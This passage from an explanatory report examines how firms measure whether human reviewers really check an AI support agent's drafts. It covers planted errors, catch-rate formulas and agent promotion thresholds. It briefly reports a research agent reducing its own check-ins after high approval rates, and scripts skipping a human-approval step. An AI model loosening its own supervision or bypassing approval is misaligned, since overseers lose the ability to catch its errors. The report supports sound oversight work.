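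The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests using known bad outputs or replaying near misses, so the retailer could start with the 20 errors its reviewers caught. Lijo tested an AI reviewer by planting figures from the wrong period, figures from another company and figures with transposed digits. The retailer could plant similar errors, such as last year's returns deadline, another customer's order number and a refund of $54 instead of $45.

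But if the retailer copies only errors that reviewers caught, the test set will leave out the kinds they usually miss, which probably include omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. People may miss different errors than AI reviewers do, but the test set should include drafts that leave out a deadline or a necessary question.

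How often reviewers catch an error also depends on its size. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's scores for teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the scores wrong. The experts caught 29% of the scores that were off by two points and 55% of those that were off by four. A firm that plants only glaring errors will therefore overestimate the share of errors its reviewers catch.

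Hiding and blocking the planted errors takes care, because a real customer still needs a correct answer. The retailer can take a draft reply to a live message, change one fact on the reviewer's screen and keep the original. If the reviewer corrects the fact, her reply can go out. If she clicks send without correcting it, the software holds the message, and someone else checks the original draft and sends it. Replaying old messages avoids this delay, but a reviewer who looks up the order will see that the case is already closed. The retailer should first test the block on its own email addresses, because if the block fails, a customer will receive a statement that the retailer deliberately made false.

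The firm also has to decide in advance what counts as a catch. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 people reviewed an AI's data analysis containing eight planted defects. The researchers counted a catch only if they could tie it to words the participant had written. For the retailer, a reasonable rule is that the reviewer must correct the planted error, or discard the draft and give the error as the reason. If she rewrites the greeting and leaves the wrong amount, she has missed it. It is harder to decide whether deleting the faulty sentence just to shorten the reply counts as a catch. Whichever way the firm decides, it must apply the same rule to real errors so that it can compare the two counts.

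### Results from airport screening

Airports have used planted errors for years. Many countries require threat image projection, in which software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of passengers' luggage while security staff are working. A screener's hit rate is the share of these false threats that the screener detects. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report a hit rate of 88% at one European airport and cite earlier studies with rates of about 80% to 90%.

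These rates may be high partly because many of the images look fake. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a scene that made no sense, such as a gun lying in plain view on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the software projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it projected the threat onto a bag.

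Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that hit rates probably overstate how many real threats screeners detect, but are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected images also do well on a certification test. The same may be true in customer support. If the retailer plants errors as obvious as a $4,000 refund on a $40 order, the catch rate will overstate how many real errors reviewers catch, but the retailer could still tell if the rate had halved since the spring.

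Undercover tests in the United States had far worse results. In 2015, Department of Homeland Security testers got weapons and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, as Fortune (2015) reported. The two kinds of test aren't directly comparable, because the undercover testers were trying to beat the whole checkpoint, including metal detectors, while projected images test only how well a screener reads an X-ray. Still, the gap between detection rates of 88% and 4% is a good reason not to assume that people catch real problems as often as planted ones.

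Who runs the tests also matters. The US Transportation Security Administration found deficiencies in its own covert testing that same year, according to *Aviation Security*, a report by GAO, the US government's audit office. The Council on Foreign Relations argues in a commentary on the agency's self-testing that such tests should be independent. At the retailer, the manager who wants to promote the agent shouldn't choose or score the planted errors.

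### How the test changes the reviewers

Reviewers who suspect a test will probably read more carefully, so Pistillo and colleagues expect tests with planted flaws to overstate how often reviewers catch errors in ordinary work. Planting errors also makes errors more common. If 2% or 3% of the retailer's drafts contain a material error, adding 60 faulty drafts to 1,900 would at least double that share.

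People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of images contained a target as when 50% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce such misses. The only one that worked was mixing in bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also led them to report more targets that weren't there.

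So if the retailer plants errors often and tells reviewers which ones they missed, the reviewers may become more careful. But the catch rate it measures then applies only while the planting continues. Airports deal with this by never ending their tests. A firm that wants to know how its reviewers normally perform should plant errors sparingly over a longer period and withhold the results until the end.

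Staff who discover that their employer has been feeding them false drafts may stop trusting both the queue and their managers. The firm can avoid this by announcing that it plants errors without saying when they will appear. It also has to decide what happens to people who miss them. Mitchell and colleagues call this monitoring workplace surveillance and warn that firms could reuse the data in performance evaluations. They suggest that a missed error could instead trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Airport screeners in the EU face stricter rules. Those who fall below a minimum hit rate have to take remedial training and pass a test before returning to work.

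The retailer wouldn't have enough data to treat individuals that way. If ten reviewers each see six of the 60 planted errors and have a 40% chance of catching each one, about one reviewer in 20 will miss all six by chance.

### From the catch rate to the number of errors

Suppose the retailer's reviewers catch 24 of the 60 planted errors, a catch rate of 40%. If they catch real errors at the same rate and never raise false alarms, the total is easy to calculate:

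true errors = errors caught ÷ catch rate = 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50

Reviewers therefore missed about 30 material errors. Nearly all of these will have gone to customers, though a few may have been in drafts that reviewers discarded for other reasons. About 2.6% of the opened drafts contained a material error, compared with the 1.1% that reviewers corrected.

Sixty planted errors is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 29% to 53%, which implies between 38 and 70 errors in all. With only 15 planted errors and six catches, the estimated total would range from 31 to 101.

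These ranges are still a little too narrow because they ignore chance variation in the 20. Reviewers with a true catch rate of 40% could easily have caught 16 or 24 of 50 errors. Allowing for this too widens the retailer's range to roughly 32 to 79. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies a similar correction to a classifier that compares peer reviews. It accounts for both kinds of uncertainty by repeating the calculation 10,000 times with resampled data and redrawn accuracy rates.

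The bigger risk is that reviewers catch planted and real errors at different rates. If the planted errors were twice as easy to spot, reviewers would have caught only 20% of the real errors, and the drafts would have contained 100. A confidence interval doesn't account for this difference. In the peer review study, the researchers assumed that accuracy rates from one set of comparisons applied to another, and called this "plausible but untested". The same is true of the retailer's assumption that reviewers catch both kinds of error at the same rate.

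The assumption is safer if the retailer calculates a separate catch rate for each kind of error. Suppose reviewers caught 18 of the 30 planted wrong amounts and six of the 30 planted omissions, and that the 20 real errors they caught were 15 wrong amounts and five omissions. The estimate is then 25 real wrong amounts (15 ÷ 0.6) and 25 real omissions (5 ÷ 0.2). The total is still 50, but the retailer can now estimate that reviewers missed about ten wrong amounts and 20 omissions. It would have thought omissions were the smaller problem if it had looked only at the corrections.

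### When reviewers raise false alarms

Sometimes a reviewer "corrects" a refund amount that was already right. If the firm counts such changes as caught errors, it needs a more general formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation, which rearranges the same kind of equation as the one for the override rate. If p is the observed rate, e the true error rate, c the catch rate and f the share of correct drafts in which reviewers raise a false alarm, the Rogan–Gladen formula is:

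e = (p − f) ÷ (c − f)

If f is zero, the formula divides the observed rate by the catch rate. When errors are rare, even a small f changes the estimate a lot, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also notes for automated content labels. If the retailer's reviewers raised false alarms on 0.5% of correct drafts, the estimate would fall from 50 errors to about 27, because nearly half of the 20 apparent catches would be false. The experts in *EduPanel* rejected 10% of the AI's correct scores, and at that rate the formula would give the retailer a negative number of errors. The best protection is to have someone verify each apparent catch, as the retailer did to get its count of 20.

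The formula also becomes unstable when reviewers' catch rate is barely higher than their false-alarm rate, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). If reviewers catch nothing, the formula has nothing to scale up, so a near-zero rate from a checker that misses most errors is very weak evidence of the true rate, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out. If there were ten errors, reviewers with a 40% catch rate would almost certainly catch at least one, but reviewers with a 5% catch rate would miss all ten 60% of the time.

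### Two readers checking the same drafts

A firm that doesn't want to plant errors can have two people check the same drafts without seeing each other's work or the approving reviewer's edits. Suppose Carla and Dev each read 1,000 of the retailer's drafts. Carla finds 12 material errors, Dev finds ten, and four of these are the same. Carla thus found four of Dev's ten, which suggests that she catches 40% of errors. If her 12 are 40% of the total, there are 30:

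true errors = Carla's errors × Dev's errors ÷ shared errors = 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

Together they found 18 different errors, so they both missed an estimated 12 more. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations from the number of marked animals they catch a second time.

This method uses real errors and doesn't require the firm to deceive anybody, but it is slow. At two minutes a draft, Carla and Dev would each need 33 hours. The estimate also depends heavily on the overlap. It would be 40 if they had shared three errors and 24 if they had shared five.

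The calculation assumes that the readers' findings are independent, meaning that Carla is no more likely to find an error if Dev found it too. That is rarely quite true, because some errors are easier to see. Both readers will find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. In the extreme case, the drafts might also contain 20 omissions that neither reader could have noticed. Carla and Dev would still report 12, ten and four, giving an estimate of 30 when the true number was 50. Litvak's seven undetected omissions show that this can happen even with more than two reviewers.

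The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers know different things. If Carla knows the returns policy and Dev knows shipping, for example, they will find few of the same errors, which raises the estimate. For two people with similar training, the bigger problem is probably that some errors are harder to spot than others, so the retailer should treat 30 as closer to a minimum than a best guess.

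### What the Agent Reliability Profile asks for

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, the working draft that the non-profit MLCommons and its co-authors circulated in September 2026, combines several of these methods. It proposes a standard document, the Agent Reliability Profile, in which a bank states what an agent may do and how the bank knows that the agent stays within those limits. The draft sorts agents into five tiers of autonomy, from T0 to T4. At T2 a person approves every material action, while at T3 the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain.

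If the logs of a T2 agent consistently show reflexive acceptance, it counts as T3. To show that approval is real, the bank has to provide evidence of:

- how long reviewers take to approve
- how often they edit or reject what the agent proposes
- whether the screen shows what the action will affect and what the consequences will be
- the quality of a sample of their reviews
- whether they catch harmless but materially wrong proposals, which the bank plants from time to time and blocks before they take effect (the draft calls this habituation testing)

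The retailer's manager takes a low edit rate as a sign that the agent no longer needs a reviewer, but according to the Profile, consistently low edit and rejection rates can be a sign that reviewers aren't really checking the drafts. Planted errors help to tell which is true, because attentive reviewers of a good agent will change few drafts but still catch most of the planted errors.

The draft doesn't say how long an approval should take or how many planted errors reviewers should catch. It acknowledges that these indicators need calibration, and that staff need labour protections and safeguards against punitive use of the results. It also leaves open whether planted errors predict how reviewers respond to unusual real cases. A reviewer who reliably spots planted refund errors might still approve an inappropriately cheerful reply to the first customer who reports a kettle catching fire.

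## The promotion rules firms use

The Agent Reliability Profile sets no threshold that a bank's figures must meet before an agent may do more on its own. Some vendors, consultants and individual practitioners do give numbers. Fitkin, a partner at Metacto, a consultancy that builds agents for clients, describes the firm's rule in *How We Decide When an Agent Hands Off to a Human*. In *When to Let Your AI Employee Act Without Review*, Newlin (2026) recommends a rule to customers of Viktor, which sells an AI "employee" that works in Slack. Nylas publishes one for developers.

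The other rules in the table come from individuals. Tian Pan's website, tianpan.co, gives an example of a rule, introduced with the words "something like". *Shadow to Autopilot*, a separate article on the same site, is about approval rates. *Autonomy Levels* is a page on a personal website.

| Source | Measure | Threshold | Volume or period | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitkin (Metacto, consultancy) | How often staff agreed with the agent | About 95%, set by the client | None given | Anything that can't be undone within the business day, that a regulator, auditor or contract reserves for a person, that first tells a customer about a problem, or that decides about a person |
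| Newlin (Viktor, vendor) | Runs in a row with no material correction | 10 for internal tasks, 20 for external ones | The streak itself | Customer emails, payments, published content, mass updates to records |
| Nylas (vendor) | Wrong messages among the drafts, then a comparison with what a person would approve | No wrong messages; no figure for the comparison | At least 14 days, then at least 100 messages | Money, contracts, legal positions |
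| tianpan.co (practitioner's example) | Errors in actions that change something; overrides; unusual decisions | Under 0.5%; under 3%; no spikes above two standard deviations | 500 operations or 30 days, whichever is later | Separate thresholds for each level of risk |
| tianpan.co, second article (practitioner) | Approval rate within a narrow category | 95% counts as evidence | "High and stable" | The firm defines the category before testing |
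| *Autonomy Levels* (personal website) | Approval rate | Above 95% | 30 days | One class of action at a time |

Most of these rules apply to one kind of task at a time. Fitkin says that fifty approvals on invoice coding are no evidence of how the agent handles new vendors. Matthew Meeks at Front, who aims for drafts 80% similar to what his team would send, also decides topic by topic whether the agent can send messages on its own.

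### What the rules would mean for the retailer

The retailer's reviewers opened 1,900 drafts in four weeks and corrected a material error in 20 of them. Whether the agent passes depends on the rule, and sometimes on a detail the rule doesn't specify.

Fitkin calculates agreement from approvals, edits and escalations but doesn't say whether an edited draft counts as agreement. The retailer's agent scores 63% if edited drafts don't count and 89% if they do, and it fails either way. Counting only material corrections as disagreement would raise the score to 99%, and the agent would pass easily.

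Newlin does define a clean run. Formatting changes don break the streak, but corrections to numbers, recipients or substantive wording do. The retailer's agent needed such a correction about once in every 95 drafts, so it had roughly an 81% chance of passing a 20-run test on its first 20 drafts. It still couldn't send anything on its own, because Newlin keeps customer email under review however long the streak.

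An agent fails the Nylas rule if it writes even one wrong message in 14 days, and the retailer's agent averaged ten in that time. The rule is much easier to pass when the agent writes fewer drafts. An equally accurate agent that wrote five a day would produce only 70 in 14 days and have nearly an even chance of passing. Nylas then has developers run the whole sending process with the last step switched off. Once the agent starts sending, they limit it to five messages an hour for the first day, so if the promotion was a mistake, at most 120 messages go out that day.

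The agent would also fail the example at tianpan.co, because reviewers corrected material errors in 1.1% of the drafts, more than twice the 0.5% limit. That article recommends promoting in stages, such as refunds under $50 first, then under $100, then under $200. Under its rules, an agent automatically returns to the previous level if errors exceed 5% in an hour. But that is ten times the promotion limit, so an agent whose error rate rose from 0.5% to 4% would keep sending until somebody noticed the trend. An agent also drops back if its override rate doubles, but this won't help much if nobody reviews the messages before they go out.

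Nearly all of these results would look better if the reviewers stopped reading the drafts. The error rate at tianpan.co might not, if the firm had another way of finding errors.

### Where the 95% comes from

The most popular cut-off, roughly 95% unmodified approvals, has little evidence to support it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), which draws on 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records, cites one practitioner article that proposes it as a starting policy, by Bala Priya C on DevOps.com. The article reports no measurement to support the cut-off, and Jarmak writes that the number has "no claim to universality". Jarmak recommends that each team decide what difference in performance matters to it and collect enough observations to detect that difference.

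Fitkin, *Autonomy Levels* and tianpan.co also give 95%, and they don't base it on a measurement either. The sources may have taken the figure from one another, or they may have chosen it because it is a round number. They also define the rate differently. Priya C counts only unmodified approvals, while the others count approvals or agreement more loosely.

*Hedwig* (2026) describes a research coding agent that relaxes its own supervision at this level. In a test with simulated users, one user whom the researchers had scripted to be permissive approved 19 of 20 decisions. From that 95% approval rate, the agent inferred that the user wanted fewer check-ins. It stopped waiting for approval of low-risk plans but still required it for security-sensitive files and other serious risks. The approval rate was a sensible basis for guessing what the user wanted, but it didn't measure the quality of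 the agent's work because the researchers had fixed it in advance through the user's temperament.

A high approval rate also doesn't show what was wrong with the runs that reviewers didn't approve. Fitkin reports that on a compliance platform Metacto built for a client called Alliant, reviewers approved 96% of 1,284 runs, and calls this the promotion evidence. The other 51 or so runs would have gone ahead if the agents had been acting alone. Some may have been harmless, but Fitkin doesn't say.

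The 96% also combines eleven workflows, even though Metacto's rule requires a separate record for each type of task. If each workflow had the same number of runs, ten could have been at 97% and the eleventh at 86%.

tianpan.co tells of a financial technology company whose agent suggested which transactions to approve. The approval rates looked great, but three weeks later the company found that the agent was approving too few transactions from users who didn't speak English, in a pattern that followed their names and not their risk. The company isn't named, so the story is hard to check, but an average can easily hide a problem that affects a small group.

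An approval rate can be 100% even when the agent is always wrong. Jarmak gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its time window or target. Without the reviewer, the agent would make the same mistake every time.

### The Digital Apprentice rule

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, write their promotion rule as a formula. Both work at Pheo, a company that makes software for controlling agents. In their scheme an agent moves up through several tiers, separately for each skill, and the last step takes it from drafts that a person approves to acting on its own. The formula uses these symbols:

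- W_t is the latest window, a batch of N consecutive outputs for one skill. W_{t−3} is the batch three windows earlier, and the windows don't overlap.
- c(x) is 1 if output x required a human correction and 0 if it didn't.
- ρ(W) is the correction rate, the sum of c(x) over the window divided by the number of outputs in it.
- τ_corr is the highest correction rate the firm will accept.
- Q(x) is an optional quality score for output x, τ is the lowest acceptable score, and p is the share of outputs that must reach it.
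- H_auth is 1 if a person has recorded their authorization and 0 otherwise.

The agent moves up a tier only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. ρ(W_t) < ρ(W_{t−3})
2. ρ(W_t) ≤ τ_corr
3. If the firm has a validated quality scorer, at least a share p of the outputs in W_t score τ or higher
4. H_auth = 1

Weber and Taneja compare windows three apart to allow for normal variation, but they don't suggest values for N, τ_corr, τ or p. The system automatically moves the agent down a tier when the correction rate exceeds a set limit, or when the agent is too uncertain because the work no longer resembles what it has seen before. To return to the higher tier, the agent must meet all the conditions again and receive a new authorization.

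Suppose the retailer treats each week's 475 opened drafts as a window, counts only material corrections and sets the ceiling at 1%. Its reviewers' 20 corrections came to eight in the first week, then five, four and three. The rate in week 4 is 0.6%, which is under the ceiling and lower than the 1.7% in week 1, so the agent passes both correction tests. Here are two ways this could have happened, each with 40 errors in total:

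| Week | Errors corrected | If the agent improved: errors made (catch rate) | If the reviewers tired: errors made (catch rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 (50%) | 10 (80%) |
| 2 | 5 | 10 (50%) | 10 (50%) |
| 3 | 4 | 8 (50%) | 10 (40%) |
| 4 | 3 | 6 (50%) | 10 (30%) |

If the reviewers got tired, the agent is no better in week 4 than it was in week 1. If they had kept catching 80% of errors, they would have corrected eight every week, and the agent would have failed both tests.

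Weber and Taneja acknowledge this problem and recommend monitoring reviewers and occasionally planting errors, but neither is a condition in the formula. A firm that adopts the rule could add a condition, such as a minimum share of planted errors that reviewers must catch.

The quality score could also help, provided it doesn't come from the same reviewers. One of the scorers Weber and Taneja describe compares outputs with examples people have already approved. If those people were careless, the score could reflect their mistakes.

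Automatic demotion has a similar weakness. Once an agent acts on its own, people step in only when something unusual comes up, so the correction rate can stay low while errors increase. The uncertainty trigger still works without reviewers. It might catch a flood of messages about a product recall, but it would probably miss a wrong answer to an ordinary returns question.

The improvement test can also fail very good agents. If reviewers corrected nothing in the latest window and nothing three windows earlier, the agent fails because zero isn't less than zero. An agent with a low, steady correction rate passes only when the latest window is better by chance, which happens slightly less than half the time. The firm could fix this by changing "lower than" to "no higher than", but then an agent would also pass if its reviewers had stopped correcting anything months ago.

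### Messages that no record can promote

Fitkin, Newlin and Nylas all keep some actions under review no matter how good the agent's record is. These exclusions may do more to prevent serious harm than the thresholds do, because they still apply when the approval figures are misleading.

The three sources disagree about email, though. Newlin reasons that a sent email can't be unsent, so email to customers always needs review. Newlin also excludes payments and published content, which leaves little for the 20-run threshold to apply to. Nylas agrees that email can't be unsent but allows routine messages to go out without review if the firm can recover from a wrong one. Fitkin excludes anything that can't be undone within the business day, which, taken literally, would rule out every email.

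Much of this depends on whether sending a correction counts as undoing the mistake. If the retailer's agent gives the wrong Sunday opening hours, a second email an hour later fixes nearly everything, but it does very little if the agent has sent one customer's address to another. Either error could occur in a reply to a simple question, so a list of safe topics can't rule out the worse one. Software can stop some misdirected messages, for instance by checking every recipient against a list of permitted addresses, as Nylas advises.

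In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) use severity to decide which actions can be promoted. Their software sorts an agent's actions into 33 classes, 13 of which can never be promoted, including deleting repositories and changing secrets such as passwords. They argue that an unrecoverable action stays unrecoverable however clean the record is.

An exclusion also has to work in practice. Jarmak likewise recommends permanent human approval for irreversible actions, but found that missing components in a personal approval queue let scripts skip the step where they should have waited for a person.

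### Routing by the agent's own confidence

Some software decides whether to send each message individually, without waiting for a record of approvals. Weav's *Email settings* describes a system in which the agent writes a reply and gives it a confidence score. If the score is below a safety floor, the conversation goes to a person. If it reaches the threshold the firm has chosen, the software sends the reply. Replies with scores in between become drafts.

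The firm sets the threshold with a slider that runs from "low confidence", which sends the most replies automatically, to "never auto-send". Weav advises new teams to start with one of the two stricter sending settings, review the drafts for a week, and loosen the setting only once quality is consistently strong. Even if a team follows this advice, the agent can send its most confident replies from the first day, before anyone has approved a draft.

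Using the agent's confidence score avoids relying on reviewers, but it works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. A score is well calibrated if, for example, nine in ten replies scored at 90% are correct. Weav describes its settings in words such as "balanced" and doesn't give an error rate for any of them. Fitkin calls confidence the agent's opinion of itself and bases promotion on staff agreement instead, though staff agreement isn't an error rate either.

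The two can also be connected, as in the T-Tech system for support cases. If its operators had approved errors without reading them, the model that decides when to hold back could learn to let the same errors through.

Confidence-based routing also changes the acceptance rate. Suppose the retailer's agent is confident about 1,000 of the 1,900 opened drafts, and reviewers sent 900 of those 1,000 unchanged, along with 300 of the remaining 900. If the software starts sending the 1,000 itself, the unchanged-send rate for the drafts that people still open falls from 63% to 33%, although the agent hasn't changed.

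Lowering the threshold after the remaining drafts have been good makes some sense, because the drafts just below it are the next ones the software would send. But reviewers no longer see the replies above the threshold, so they won't find mistakes in the agent's high-confidence replies.

### Whether anyone has tested a threshold

To validate a threshold, a firm would have to promote some kinds of message, count the material errors in what the agent then sent, and check whether the kinds with better scores before promotion had fewer errors afterwards. None of the rules above comes with such figures, and no one seems to have tested a published threshold this way.

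Fitkin reports that analysts on the Alliant platform produced 1.67 times as much as before, but gives no error rate for work that went ahead without approval. Newlin tells customers to check one in five outputs after promotion and to return the task to full review if they find a material error. Those checks would show how often unapproved work contains errors, but Newlin doesn't report any results. In Weber and Taneja's pilot, an AI judge scored answers to 40 to 60 prompts under each condition, but the pilot didn't test their promotion rule.

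The largest set of figures from agents already in use comes from Salesforce, which sells customer-service software. According to Fitkin, its customers' agents solved seven in ten chats without human help, and the share that agents passed to people held steady at 32% between February 2025 and April 2026. The data cover only businesses that kept agents running in every month of that period, so they leave out any that stopped using them. Fitkin cites no error rate for the solved chats.

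Taneja and Weber criticise the common rule of ten clean approvals because the number isn't derived from anything. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* instead calculates the required streak from the failure rate a firm will tolerate, and gets between 29 and 149 approvals for most of the actions that can be promoted. But Taneja and Weber admit that longer streaks don't solve the main problem, which is that the log counts only actions a person passed. If the reviewer was stopping the bad ones, a clean record is evidence about the reviewer. They know of no way to solve this from the log alone.

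As an alternative, *Soei* (2026) proposes basing the promotion of coding agents on checks of the work itself. An agent may hand back its edits without approval of each step if every claim it makes about its work has either passed a check or been flagged. People review only the flagged claims. The agent automatically loses this permission if later tests go badly, for example after a model upgrade. The retailer could have software compare the refund amount in each draft with the order, whether or not a reviewer had read the draft. That would catch "$40" where the order says "$400", but not a missing deadline.

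### A team that kept its approval step

PegasusAI Studio lets scientists use AI agents to build and run large computations on shared research computers. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) describe three levels of autonomy in *Pegasus AI Studio*. At "assist", the agent only answers questions and proposes changes. At "approve", it acts but needs confirmation for riskier steps. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. They run the system at "approve" and haven't moved any class of action to "autopilot".

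The agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. It needs permission to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, partly because it could otherwise change its own permission settings. It also needs permission every time it submits a computation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

The team had successes it could have used to argue for more autonomy. In one case study, a computation to reconstruct an image of a black hole failed twice. The agent found the cause, made repairs with the user's approval and resubmitted the work. All 55 jobs succeeded less than an hour after the first failure. In another case study, an agent wrote a gravitational-wave analysis that completed all 350 of its jobs.

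Thareja and colleagues didn't think this was enough. Letting the agent resubmit work after a repair, for instance, would require evidence that it can do so reliably without human correction. They had no user feedback yet, they had picked the case studies themselves, and most users so far were the system's developers or collaborators who already knew the underlying software. A support manager who has promised to cut staff is probably under more pressure than they were to let an agent act on its own.

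Their software collects this evidence when a computation fails and the user runs it again. It records how the second run ended and asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. The user can answer yes, partly, no, or that they didn't try it. This measures what happened after the agent's advice, which an approval can't do. The method is harder to copy in customer support, because an email with the wrong refund amount still sends without an error.

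## What a threshold can establish

The PegasusAI team decided that a few successful repairs were too little evidence to let their agent act alone. A firm can calculate how much evidence would be enough, and most published promotion rules require far less.

### How many clean drafts are enough

If the agent makes a material error in a share e of its drafts, and the drafts are independent of one another, the chance that n drafts in a row contain no error is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1%, the agent would still get through 100 drafts without an error 37% of the time, so 100 clean drafts are weak evidence that the rate is below 1%. The usual convention is to rule out an error rate only if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives this test is the 95% upper bound, which solves the equation

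(1 − e)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so n × e is about 3 and

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were reporting series of operations with no deaths. They give the rule for samples of more than 30 patients. For smaller samples, the exact solution is better: 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* sets out for small medical trials.

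| Clean drafts | Highest error rate they can't rule out | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | Newlin's streak for internal tasks |
| 20 | 13.9% | Newlin's streak for external tasks |
| 280 | 1.1% | Nylas's 14 days, for an agent that writes 20 drafts a day |
| 500 | 0.6% | The minimum volume in the rule that asks for an error rate under 0.5% |
| 598 | 0.5% | What that rule would need |

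Even if all 500 operations are free of errors, they can't establish an error rate below 0.5%. The rule also allows some errors. An agent with two errors in 500 operations passes with an observed error rate of 0.4%, but the upper bound on its true rate is 1.3%. To show that the rate is below 0.5%, the firm would need about 950 operations if one contained an error and about 1,260 if two did.

The 25.9% bound means only that ten clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of one in four. Taneja and Weber point out that it is easy to misread as the chance that the eleventh run will fail. That chance would be one in 12, or 8.3%, if every failure rate from 0% to 100% had seemed equally likely beforehand.

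Real drafts aren't independent, which makes these bounds too optimistic. If the retailer's agent has misunderstood the returns policy, it will get every question about that part of the policy wrong, and a month in which nobody asks will look clean. Vets have the same problem with cows, because animals in one herd tend to be either all healthy or all exposed. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains the standard correction, which is to multiply the required sample by a design effect:

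design effect = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

Here b is the number of animals sampled from each herd, and ρ measures how alike animals in the same herd are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). Suppose the retailer has 300 clean drafts, ten for each of 30 kinds of question, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 2.8, so the 300 drafts give about as much information as 107 independent ones, and the upper bound is roughly 2.8% instead of 1%. The 0.2 is a guess, and the retailer would have to estimate ρ from how its errors cluster, which is difficult if it hasn't found any errors.

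The bound also covers only the agent and the kinds of message in the sample. Newlin restarts the count when the task's rules, its audience or a connected tool changes, even if nothing has gone wrong. A new version of the underlying model is an equally good reason to restart it.

### When reviewers miss errors

So far, "clean" has meant that the drafts contained no material error. In practice the firm knows only that reviewers didn't correct one. If reviewers catch a share s of the errors, the chance that a draft leads to a correction is e × s, so the chance of n drafts without a correction is (1 − e × s)^n. The bound becomes

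upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (n × s)

If the retailer's reviewers catch a third of errors, as the physicians in Biro's study did, 300 apparently clean drafts put the upper bound on the agent's error rate at 3% instead of 1%. A 1% bound would take 900 such drafts. At the same catch rate, an agent that makes an error 78% of the time could still produce ten apparently clean runs.

Veterinary tests also miss some cases. *Combining information from surveys of several species* puts the share of infected animals the test detects into the same formula to calculate how likely surveys in Sweden, Finland and Norway were to find a parasite in wild animals if it was there. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes the general task as "quantifying the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence".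 Similarly, when a medical trial reports no harmful effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients were studied and how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. A streak of approvals shows how many drafts were approved, but not how thoroughly anyone checked them.

The analyst firm IDC (2026) lists six conditions that a company should meet before it lets an AI system act alone. One is a period in which people made no corrections of high or critical severity. This condition is sensible if reviewers are attentive, but a team that approves everything without reading it will always meet it.

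Missed errors also change what a 95% acceptance rate means. The Rogan–Gladen formula can correct for them, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives an equivalent correction for errors by people who grade AI answers. Suppose the retailer's reviewers approve 98% of good drafts and change the other 2% unnecessarily. If they catch 80% of bad drafts, a 95% acceptance rate implies that about 96% of the drafts were good. If they catch a third of them, it implies 90%, and if they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it implies only 74%.

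### What an average hides

Suppose the retailer's agent writes 900 drafts about order status and 100 about refunds. Reviewers accept 98% of the order-status drafts and 68% of the refund drafts, or 950 of the 1,000 overall, so the agent meets a 95% threshold. Refunds are a tenth of the drafts but account for 32 of the 50 that reviewers didn't accept. If the firm then lets the agent send every message without review, about a third of the customers who ask about a refund will get a reply that staff would have changed.

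The average also depends on the mix of messages, so adding easy ones to the count can raise it enough for the agent to pass. If refunds rose to 30% of the mail after Christmas, the overall rate would fall to 89% with no change in the agent. If the manager had counted only 400 order-status drafts, the rate would have been 92%, and the agent would have failed.

Overall figures can hide other differences too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark called READY, on which the accuracy of two systems working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. This may be because the second system's errors were easier to predict.

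The retailer could solve this by setting a separate threshold for each kind of message. Drug-safety researchers do something similar when they apply the rule of three to subgroups such as age bands, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Each kind of message would then need its own evidence. If all 100 refund drafts had been free of errors, the upper bound on the error rate for refunds would still be 3%. If the retailer sorted 1,000 error-free drafts into 20 kinds of 50 each, the bound for each kind would be 5.8%.

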